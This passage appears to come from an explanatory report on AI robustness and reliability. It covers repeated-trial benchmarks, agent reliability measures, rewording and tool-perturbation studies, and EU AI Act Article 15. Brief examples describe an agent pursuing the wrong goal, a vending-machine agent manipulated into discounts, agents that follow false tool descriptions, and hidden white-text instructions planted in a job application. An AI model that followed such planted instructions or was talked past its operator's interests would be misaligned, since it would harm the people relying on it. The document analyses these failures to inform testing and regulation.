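Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Their average squared errors are equal, but only the first consistently makes the same error, like the CoinRun agent. In the paper's synthetic experiment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew. If that holds for deployed systems, their failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the CoinRun agent's consistent pursuit of the wrong goal.

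Small game-playing agents were more consistent. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then tested every agent in mazes with two objects, many of them unfamiliar. A single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted which object an agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs 89.73% of the time, although the training did not require such consistency. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. Brown and Young point out that developers of frontier AI systems also train in several stages, though a commercial assistant is very different from an agent in a two-object maze.

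Developers have tried scoring language models on each intermediate step of a long task as well as on the final result. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for this approach comes mainly from mathematical reasoning, where each step can be checked on its own. That evidence does not show that the approach would detect an agent that performs every step competently but has the wrong objective.

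## Language models and agents asked to be right every time

An AI system with the right aim and enough skill can still fail today at a task it completed yesterday. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. A small change in the question's wording can have the same effect. Of the meanings of "robust", consistency is therefore the closest to everyday reliability and to the engineers' definition of reliability as correct service over time. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the target is a correct answer, and the modifier is either the wording or the randomness in each run.

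### What an average score leaves open

Suppose a model scores 98% on a set of easy questions when it gets one try at each. If every try at every question has an independent 98% chance of success, the probability that eight tries in a row all succeed is

0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85

If the model always misses the same 2% of questions and never misses the others, it will answer 98% of the questions correctly eight times in a row.

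Let pᵢ be the chance that the model gets question i right on one try. Its average score is the mean of the pᵢ, and the share of questions it gets right k times in a row is the mean of the pᵢᵏ. A model that averages 98% can get anywhere from 85% to 98% of the questions right eight times in a row, depending on how the pᵢ are spread. For example, a model that has an even chance on 4% of the questions and is always right on the rest averages 98%, and it gets about 96% of them right eight times in a row. A tester has to ask each question several times to distinguish models with the same average.

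### Humanity's First Exam

Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions that are easy for people. They collected social media posts about models failing at elementary tasks, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Every question had to be simple to explain and solvable without expertise, and it had to seem absurd for a leading model to get it wrong. At least one of five models also had to answer it incorrectly at least once in four tries.

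The researchers then wrote variants of each question that changed names, order or details of the picture but kept the task and its difficulty. Four people tried each original question without tools, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than three of them solved. An audit removed 115 of the remaining 251 groups for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and similar flaws. The final exam has 136 groups of four questions.

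Eighteen models had six tries at each question. From these, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would be right on all of four tries at one question, and on all 16 tries at a group of four questions (four tries each). A single wrong answer lowers these scores sharply. If a model is right on five of its six tries at a question, only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four tries leave out the wrong one, so its four-try score for that question is one third.

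| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries at a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
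| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The best five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on all 16.

GPT-6.2 Astra comes close to a model that always misses the same questions. It was right on all 16 tries for 92.4% of the groups. That figure would have been 70% (0.978¹⁶) with independent errors, and 91% (0.978⁴) if the model always missed the same 2.2% of questions, scattered at random over the groups. GPT-6.2 Sol solved slightly more questions at least once but fewer every time, although the differences between the two models are within the margins of error. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-try measure came from questions that a model missed on every try, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

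A mistake in the answer key would also look like an error that a model makes every time. Kelly and colleagues used another model to review the failures, and it flagged only about 3% of the wrong answers as possibly defensible.

A person trying one of the final original questions was right 90.8% of the time, and 12 of the 18 models scored higher on a single try at the whole exam. Kelly and colleagues did not test people on repeats or variants, so the exam does not show that the models are less consistent than people.

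### Counting, pointing and extra reasoning

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture (31%) or miscounted objects (23%). Some of this concentration is expected because 58% of the questions include pictures, but people did best on the visual questions and worst on mathematics and reasoning, where the models did best. Many failures were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. In 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a detail that the question had changed, and solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. These shares are approximate because one of the 18 models sorted the errors. A second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

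Most current models can generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can set its length. More reasoning helped mainly with text and symbols. Gemini 4 Carbon's 16-try score rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions. Gemini 4 Neon did no better overall with more reasoning.

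GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries at both levels of reasoning effort. The share it got right all four times rose from 90.7% at the lower level to 97.5% at the higher one. Extra reasoning made it more consistent on questions it could already solve, but did not help with the roughly 2% it got wrong every time.

### Questions chosen because a model had missed them

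Some model had answered each original question and variant wrongly during the writing, so the error rates measure performance on known weak spots. A user who asks ordinary easy questions should see far fewer errors. Suppose one easy question in 50 would have met this condition for inclusion, and a model gets 2% of those wrong and none of the others. Its error rate on all easy questions would then be 0.04%, and it would answer 16 in a row correctly more than 99% of the time. The Ballista team, which also chose its test values to cause failures, gave a similar warning about reading its failure rates as predictions for normal use.

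The filter distorts comparisons between the 18 models less, because 16 of them came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. It does put older models such as GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage, because the questions were chosen partly for having tripped them up. The exam is good evidence that leading models can solve a simple problem and then fail a near copy of it, but not of how often this happens in ordinary use. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) corrected existing benchmarks and looked for the hardest one on which a model scores 100%, a method that does not depend on earlier failures.

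### Measuring the reliability of agents

A wrong answer to a question about mugs is harmless, but an agent that books flights or edits databases can do damage with one wrong step. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to divide an agent's reliability into four parts:

- *consistency*, whether repeated runs under the same conditions turn out the same;
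- *robustness*, whether performance holds up when conditions change;
- *predictability*, whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success;
- *safety*, how often the agent breaks its rules and how much harm results.

Robustness is thus one component of reliability here, whereas Avižienis and colleagues placed both under dependability.

For one task, the consistency of the outcome is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs give 1, and three in five give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that does not simply repeat the accuracy score. They define robustness as accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1, and they tested three kinds of change:

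- *Wording.* A language model rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user. A question about the population of the French capital might end with "latest census pls".
- *Surroundings.* Data fields got new names, times switched from the 24-hour to the 12-hour clock, and responses arrived inside an extra layer of formatting.
- *Faults.* A test program interfered with 20% of the agent's calls to its tools, simulating timeouts, server errors and similar breakdowns.

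None of these changes came from an attacker who adapts to the system's defences. Rabanser and colleagues ran agents based on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 research problems for a general assistant, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

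Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score, which combines the first three parts, improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on GAIA. Most agents handled faults and changed formats well. Rewording still hurt several agents' performance, especially on GAIA, where an agent that misreads the task can start an entirely different search.

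The good results on faults are less reassuring than they look, because errors rarely reach the agent. In Rabanser and colleagues' pseudocode, the test program retries a disrupted call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The probability that all three retries of a disrupted call fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, and only about 2% of all calls return an error to the agent. An agent that made ten calls would receive no errors in about four-fifths of its runs.

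### Whether reliability lags behind capability

The slow rise of the overall score also depends on how the score is calculated. Only a third of the consistency score comes from whether repeated runs succeed or fail. The rest measures whether the agent took similar steps and used similar amounts of computing, which may matter little to someone who wants only the result.

Other measurements show faster progress. Kelly and colleagues found that the chance of getting a mix of right and wrong answers in four tries at a question was 9.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.6% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Neither model had helped to select the questions. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested models three times on each case, asking them to find the cause of a failure in a computer system. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for the stronger model, Sol, than for the weaker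 one, Luna. But the share solved in some runs and not others fell from about a third with Luna to 7% or 8% with Sol. Rabanser and colleagues had found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Some of this progress follows automatically from accuracy, since a model that is nearly always right has little room to be inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds as accuracy approaches perfection, but say agents are still far from that on realistic work. *ORAgentBench* (2026) supports their point. An agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded at least once in three runs on 11 of its 34 hard planning and optimization tasks, and in all three runs on only one.

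In *New Paper*, their summary of an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in three years. They do not expect this, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before. The evidence so far suggests that consistency has improved quickly on short tasks but remains poor on long ones, and that a single reliability score hides this difference.

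### Rewording a question without changing it

A test of rewording must ensure that the new question asks the same thing. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, were unusually strict about this. One model wrote the rewordings, and the researchers discarded those that shared too many words with the original. A language model then checked that both versions asked for the same information, and a separate program checked that each implied the other. Human reviewers examined about 1,250 pairs and judged the two questions to be the same in 92% to 98% of cases. The researchers tested 13 older models, including GPT-4.1, on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematical problems.

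Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points when questions were reworded, but results on individual questions changed much more, with gains and losses largely cancelling out in the average. When Faghih and colleagues took GPT-3.5's most common result across the rewordings of each question in one factual benchmark, its score changed by half a point, but that result differed from the one on the original wording for 16% of the questions. Across all models and benchmarks, the figure reached 23%.

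Rabanser and colleagues' measure of robustness to rewording would miss such changes because it divides one average by another. If rewording turns ten successes into failures and ten failures into successes, the ratio is exactly 1.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the sensitivity to wording reported in such studies to rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong if it uses a synonym. *Brittlebench* (2026) notes that with one run per wording, a tester cannot separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation between runs. Faghih and colleagues used settings that remove deliberate randomness, but Rabanser and colleagues found that models' answers can vary slightly even then, so some of the changes may not have come from the wording.

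### False information that raises no error

Agents also depend on information from their tools and documents. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) took 25 tasks from each of two agent benchmarks and altered one source of information at a time: the user's request, the written procedure, notes carried over from earlier work, or the description of a tool. Each alteration removed necessary information or added irrelevant or false information. A second model checked that the task could still be solved, if necessary by asking the user for the missing detail.

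All ten models lost performance on both benchmarks, by an average of 22% of their normal score on one and 26% on the other. Two models with almost the same normal score could lose very different amounts. On the benchmark of professional work, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 84.0% to 80.3%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 88.0% to 47.0%. The benchmark has only 25 tasks, so one task is worth 4 points and small differences mean little, but the difference between these two losses is far too large to dismiss for that reason. The models' rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, similarly found that no ranking of coding agents by robustness held when the software that runs the model changed.

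Rewriting a tool's description did about four times as much damage as adding or removing a tool. A tool with a false description still runs, so the agent gets no sign that anything is wrong. In 30 failures that Xu and colleagues examined closely, the agent rarely questioned the altered information. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) found the same weakness in seven models, which scored 0.918 on average when the tools' interfaces changed but 0.455 when the results the tools returned were corrupted or incomplete. Agents tend to recover from failures they can see but pass on silent ones, a pattern similar to Ballista's findings.

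This is a harsher test than rewording. An agent that follows a false instruction has in one sense done what it was told, so Xu and colleagues' percentages measure both a lack of robustness and a failure to detect false instructions.

### Variation, retries and checks

Some variation is harmless or even useful. A brainstorming tool that gave everyone the same ideas would be poor, and an agent may reach a correct result by several routes. Where a person reviews the output, as with most coding assistants, an occasional bad suggestion wastes little time. Variation matters more when the output is a finding. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave agents the same financial data three times. For three leading models, all three conclusions agreed in 70% to 85% of samples, depending on the data. For a fourth model, Qwen3-32B, they agreed in 15% to 45%.

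Engineers have long built dependable systems from undependable parts, and repeated attempts can do the same for a language model. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time and its errors are independent. If there is a way to recognise a right answer, allowing up to three tries raises the success rate to 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%, because the system fails only when all three are wrong. If there isn't, taking the majority answer of three tries still gives 97.2%. But if the model always fails on the same 10% of tasks, both methods stay at 90%.

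Errors a model makes only some of the time are easier to fix than errors it makes every time. On Humanity's First Exam, four tries and a perfect checker would have raised Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's score from 68.7% to 83.6%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's from 97.8% to 97.9%. Faghih and colleagues recovered some lost accuracy by having a model reword the question for itself.

The checker is the difficult part. Software tests can check much computer code, but nothing comparable exists for counting mugs in a photograph. If a checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in five, the model with 90% success is still wrong in 0.02/0.92, or 2.2%, of cases, however often it retries. Developers often use another language model as the checker, but *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the same judge's verdicts agreed poorly when the researchers reworded its instructions.

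Asking several different models doesn't reliably solve the problem either, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on a group of four spatial questions, and 15 of the models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions had only 11 wrong answers in total. Ladkin made the same point about Horizon's safeguards.

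Retrying also assumes that the failed attempt did no harm. An agent that refunds the wrong customer cannot undo the payment by running again, so the refund has to be checked before it is sent.

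## The European Union's legal requirement that AI be robust

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to make certain AI systems robust before selling them. These *high-risk* systems include those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The main duties fall on the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The Act's articles do not define robustness, so its meaning has to come from Article 15, the recitals (explanatory passages that precede the articles) and technical standards.

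### Article 15, clause by clause

Paragraph 1 of the official text, on the European Commission's page *Article 15*, requires a high-risk system to reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to stay consistent in all three throughout its lifecycle. The word "level" makes robustness a matter of degree, as in the IEEE glossary. Recital 74, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

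Consistent performance over a lifecycle is closest to what engineers call reliability. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) observe in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act does not define consistency and that in practice assessors measure how accuracy or robustness scores vary over time. A language model with the same average score every month could pass that check even if it often gave different answers to the same question.

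Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Paragraph 3 requires providers to state levels of accuracy and how they measured them in the instructions for use. Article 13, which covers those instructions, also requires them to include the level of robustness the provider tested, but it mentions metrics only for accuracy.

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, especially those arising from interaction with people or other systems. This covers the older engineering meanings of robustness. Resilience to a fault inside the system is fault tolerance, and resilience to bad input, such as a mistyped entry, a malformed file or the oversized file that crashed Cloudflare's proxy, is robustness in IEEE's sense. It is less clear whether the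 paragraph covers an X-ray from an unfamiliar hospital, which involves no error or fault. However, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75* adds "unexpected situations" to the list, and Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read paragraph 4 as covering non-adversarial robustness, the researchers' term for resistance to changes not intended to cause harm.

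*The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes an earlier draft, which stated that systems "shall be resilient" to errors and faults. The final wording of paragraph 4, "as resilient as possible", allows for the fact that complete resilience is impossible, but Nolte and colleagues point to a tension between this wording and "appropriate" in paragraph 1. For example, training a classifier on blurred images might improve its accuracy in fog but reduce it in clear weather. Paragraph 4 on its own would seem to require this training however much accuracy was lost. Paragraph 1 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, so the more sensible reading allows a provider to stop when further resilience would reduce accuracy too much.

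Paragraph 4 also suggests achieving robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backups or fail-safe plans. This is again fault tolerance, and a backup helps when a component breaks, but a second copy of a classifier will misread the same photograph as the first. Recital 75 describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or runs outside "certain predetermined boundaries". A system that stops in fog can therefore count as robust under the recital, even though it has not maintained its performance. The Act leaves the provider to set these boundaries, which amounts to specifying a domain.

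The last part of paragraph 4 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after they go on sale to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. Suppose a hiring system wrongly gives low scores to applicants from one college. The employer then hires few of them, so the system's later training data contain few examples of their good work, and the mistake persists. The clause does not cover a model that stays fixed after sale, although such a model can also change its own inputs. In Freiesleben and Grote's example, patients who distrust a hospital's algorithm stay away whether or not it is still learning.

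Paragraph 5 treats deliberate attacks as a matter of cybersecurity. It requires systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the systems' use, outputs or performance. It lists data poisoning, tampering with ready-made components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Nolte and colleagues match this paragraph to adversarial robustness. The Act thus uses intent to separate problems that machine-learning researchers usually group together as robustness. For example, dirt on a camera lens falls under paragraph 4, while a sticker designed to cause the same mistake falls under paragraph 5.

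The division affects how a provider can prove compliance. According to *Recital 77* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a high-risk system that is also subject to the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products can meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting that law's essential requirements. The recital includes no such route for accuracy or robustness.

Paragraph 5 also lacks the words "as possible", but it probably does not demand perfect resistance to attack, because it requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Even the best classifier on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard could not meet a standard of perfect resistance, since it fails on a quarter of the images under attack. The Act also regulates whole systems, whereas machine-learning researchers mostly test models, a difference that Nolte and colleagues discuss. A vulnerable model may therefore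 be acceptable if a filter or a person reliably catches its errors.

### Dates and standards

Article 15 is not yet binding on providers. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Official Journal of the European Union published it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July 2026, and according to the National Law Review it took effect three days later. The current dates, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, are:

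- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education and credit assessment;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and machinery.

Providers are supposed to get the missing detail from *harmonised standards*. These are voluntary, but if a provider follows them, its system is presumed to comply with the law. In May 2023, two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, accepted the Commission's request to produce these standards by 30 April 2025. Tamponi and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the bodies had missed the deadline and expected to finish in early 2026. Their joint committee then had 25 projects under way and 15 published standards, some of which were international documents it had adopted.

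Only one of the adopted documents, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, dealt with robustness. It covers only neural networks and outlines three ways to assess their robustness. Statistical methods measure how far performance drops from a reference score, as the tests on damaged photographs do. Formal methods provide proofs, usually under restrictive assumptions. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgment. A second part, on formal methods, existed but was not yet a European standard, and a third part, on attacks and distribution shift, was still being planned.

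### "Under any circumstances"

The ISO/IEC report defines a robust AI system as one that performs as well as usual "under any circumstances". The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no learned model can do this, and a simpler example shows why. Suppose an X-ray detector fails and every image comes out black. If half the patients have pneumonia, no classifier can be right about more than half of them on average, because the images no longer contain any information about who is ill. A classifier that was 92% accurate would therefore lose at least 42 percentage points on average, however well it was trained.

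The definition also specifies no tolerance, so on a literal reading even a small loss counts as a failure. A coin toss would come closer to satisfying it than any useful classifier, because a coin toss is right half the time whether or not the detector works.

The US standards institute NIST uses a milder definition in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The definition comes from another international document, ISO/IEC TS 5723, and requires a system to maintain its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". A real system can meet this requirement, whereas none can cover the whole domain set by the stricter definition. But the wording lets a provider choose almost any domain it likes. It could, for example, choose only the two lighting conditions in which its system works best.

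*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), quotes the strict definition's phrase "under any circumstances" but elsewhere paraphrases the standard as referring to "varying conditions". It recommends that developers also define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Its example is a model that looks for welding defects in photographs. Experts specified an acceptable range of brightness, a rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction and a shift of up to 5 millimetres. A tester can check performance within those limits, and the system can refuse a photograph outside them, much as Recital 75 envisages.

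Such limits work best for properties that a program can measure directly. It can easily reject a photograph rotated by 35 degrees, but a change in the mix of patients at a hospital may go unnoticed for months.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues also show why maintaining a level of performance may not be enough. The strictest railway safety level requires a function to have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, whereas developers of AI models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy. A model that judged one picture a minute with 99% accuracy would make a mistake about every 100 minutes. Most of these mistakes would be harmless, but mistakes would still occur about 60 million times as often as the railway limit allows for dangerous failures. Even if the model stayed 99% accurate in all weather, it would not be safe enough to perform such a function alone.

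### One standard for everything, or one for each use

Tamponi and colleagues argue that a provider can't work out what to test from any abstract definition, and they compare two medical studies to show why. Both studies used neural networks of the same general type to detect disease in images. In one, researchers looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides and tested the network against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. They trained the network on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones.

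Both teams measured robustness by comparing the same accuracy score before and after a change, but neither result is evidence about the kind of change the other team tested. If a standard only required makers of diagnostic software to test for robustness, either study would satisfy it, even where the untested danger was more likely.

The Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, wants a small number of "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" standards for all AI systems, with rules for particular sectors only when strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues think standards that general can hardly be that prescriptive. They propose general standards for shared terms and principles, and more detailed ones for each field that list the likely perturbations and suitable tests. A public collection of methods, which providers could add to, would keep the detailed standards current.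 Their case for detail is convincing, but the standards bodies would have to review providers' additions carefully, because providers benefit from tests that their own systems pass.

There are good reasons to keep the law itself general. Article 15 has to cover hiring software, medical scanners and railway equipment, and a limit of 8/255 per pixel cannot be applied to a job application. Benchmarks can become obsolete within months, as Tamponi and colleagues acknowledge, while amending an EU law takes much longer. The standard set by a phrase such as "state of the art" can rise as methods improve, without a new vote. General words can also cover technology that legislators did not foresee. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, well before companies began to use AI agents widely, yet the clause on interaction with "other systems" can apply to agents that work together.

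These arguments support a general law, but not equally general standards. If standards bodies do not supply the detail, judges will have to do so after harm has occurred, as the High Court did for Horizon.

### Agents that fail without a fault

Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Act treats robustness mainly as resilience to technical faults. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent found suppliers and managed its stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did better at Anthropic, then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices and gave away a games console. Neither failure involved a broken component, and a backup copy of the agent would presumably have given the same discounts.

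Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness the Article 15 requirement best suited to agents. Accuracy requires a right answer, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance fairness, efficiency and local priorities, and several allocations may be defensible. Robustness concerns whether behaviour stays reliable as conditions change. However, they find that the Act largely excludes some failures, including those in which an agent's objectives change or it pursues goals in unintended ways. The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin failed in this way even though every component worked.

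The criticism is right about the Act's emphasis but somewhat overstates how narrow the legal requirement is. Under paragraph 4, robustness "may" be achieved through redundancy, so other means are possible and may be necessary. A shop assistant who talks an agent into a discount is also a natural person interacting with the system, so the requirement may cover that case. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the requirement might extend to failures among several agents, and that Article 9, which requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, could cover some of what Article 15 misses.

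Article 15 may not apply to many agents, because it covers only high-risk systems and a vending machine is not one. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would bring more agents under the article by treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the other materials suggest that such uses are feasible.

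### What an auditor would ask a provider to state

Once Article 15 applies, a provider that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers will therefore want evidence that their systems comply. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) translates Article 15 into checks such as stress testing, monitoring for changes in the data and deliberately causing faults in a realistic setting. An earlier step is to establish what the provider is claiming. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues address this in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, published in October 2026, which sets out 44 requirements for robustness audits. They define a robustness claim as an assertion that an identified system will maintain stated acceptable behaviour under specified conditions, judged by stated criteria. This is close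 to Freiesleben and Grote's target, domain and tolerance.

Suppose a company sells a system that reads applications for nursing posts and recommends whom to interview. It is high-risk because employers use it in hiring, and it runs on a language model that another company supplies. The provider's statement might include the following:

| What the provider has to state | Answer for the invented system |
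|---|---|
| Intended use | Recommending applicants for nursing posts; a recruiter makes every decision |
| System boundary | Everything from the uploaded file to the recommendation, including the outside language model |
| Changes covered | New layout, reworded sentences, spelling mistakes, hidden instructions in the file |
| Acceptance criterion | The recommendation stays the same under every tested change for at least 95% of applications |
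| Exclusions | Applications in other languages, which go straight to a recruiter |
| Outside dependencies | The provider cannot inspect the language model, and its supplier may change it |
| Reassessment | Every six months, after each change of model and before use for other kinds of post |

The company tests 2,000 applications, each with several harmless changes of layout, wording and spelling. The recommendation stays the same for 1,940 of them (97%), which meets the criterion. But the requirements also include a comparison of relevant groups. The recommendation is stable for 1,764 (98%) of the 1,800 applicants who trained in the country, but for only 176 (88%) of the 200 who trained abroad. The system therefore fails for the smaller group despite the overall result, and the provider has to investigate the failure or narrow the claim.

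Hidden instructions need a separate test. An applicant might add a line in white text telling the model to recommend them, then try another wording if the first had no effect. Results for spelling mistakes don't show how the model would respond to someone who adapts in this way. This part of the claim falls under what the Act calls cybersecurity.

The 97% figure also measures only stability. A system that rejected every applicant would score 100%, so the company needs a separate claim about the quality of its recommendations. That claim is harder to test because experienced recruiters may disagree about who deserves an interview.

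If the supplier later replaces the language model, the result describes only the old system. Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 requirements from 74 earlier studies, then surveyed 128 researchers and practitioners. After two respondents pointed out that suppliers were missing, the team added a 44th requirement to identify outside dependencies and state how limited access to them weakens the conclusion.

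About 81% of the survey's ratings agreed with the proposed requirements. This lends the requirements only modest support, because just 143 of the 1,720 people invited responded, and the researchers had found many of the candidates by searching for projects on AI robustness. People who work on a subject are likely to approve of thorough audits of it. Owotogbe and colleagues have also not yet tested whether the requirements work in real audits.

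Even a flawless audit of the nursing system would show only whether it meets the company's own criterion of 95%. Whether 95% is an "appropriate level" under Article 15 depends on how much arbitrary treatment of applicants is acceptable. A standard for recruitment software could set a figure. If no standard does, the provider chooses the figure, and a regulator or court may later decide that it was too low.
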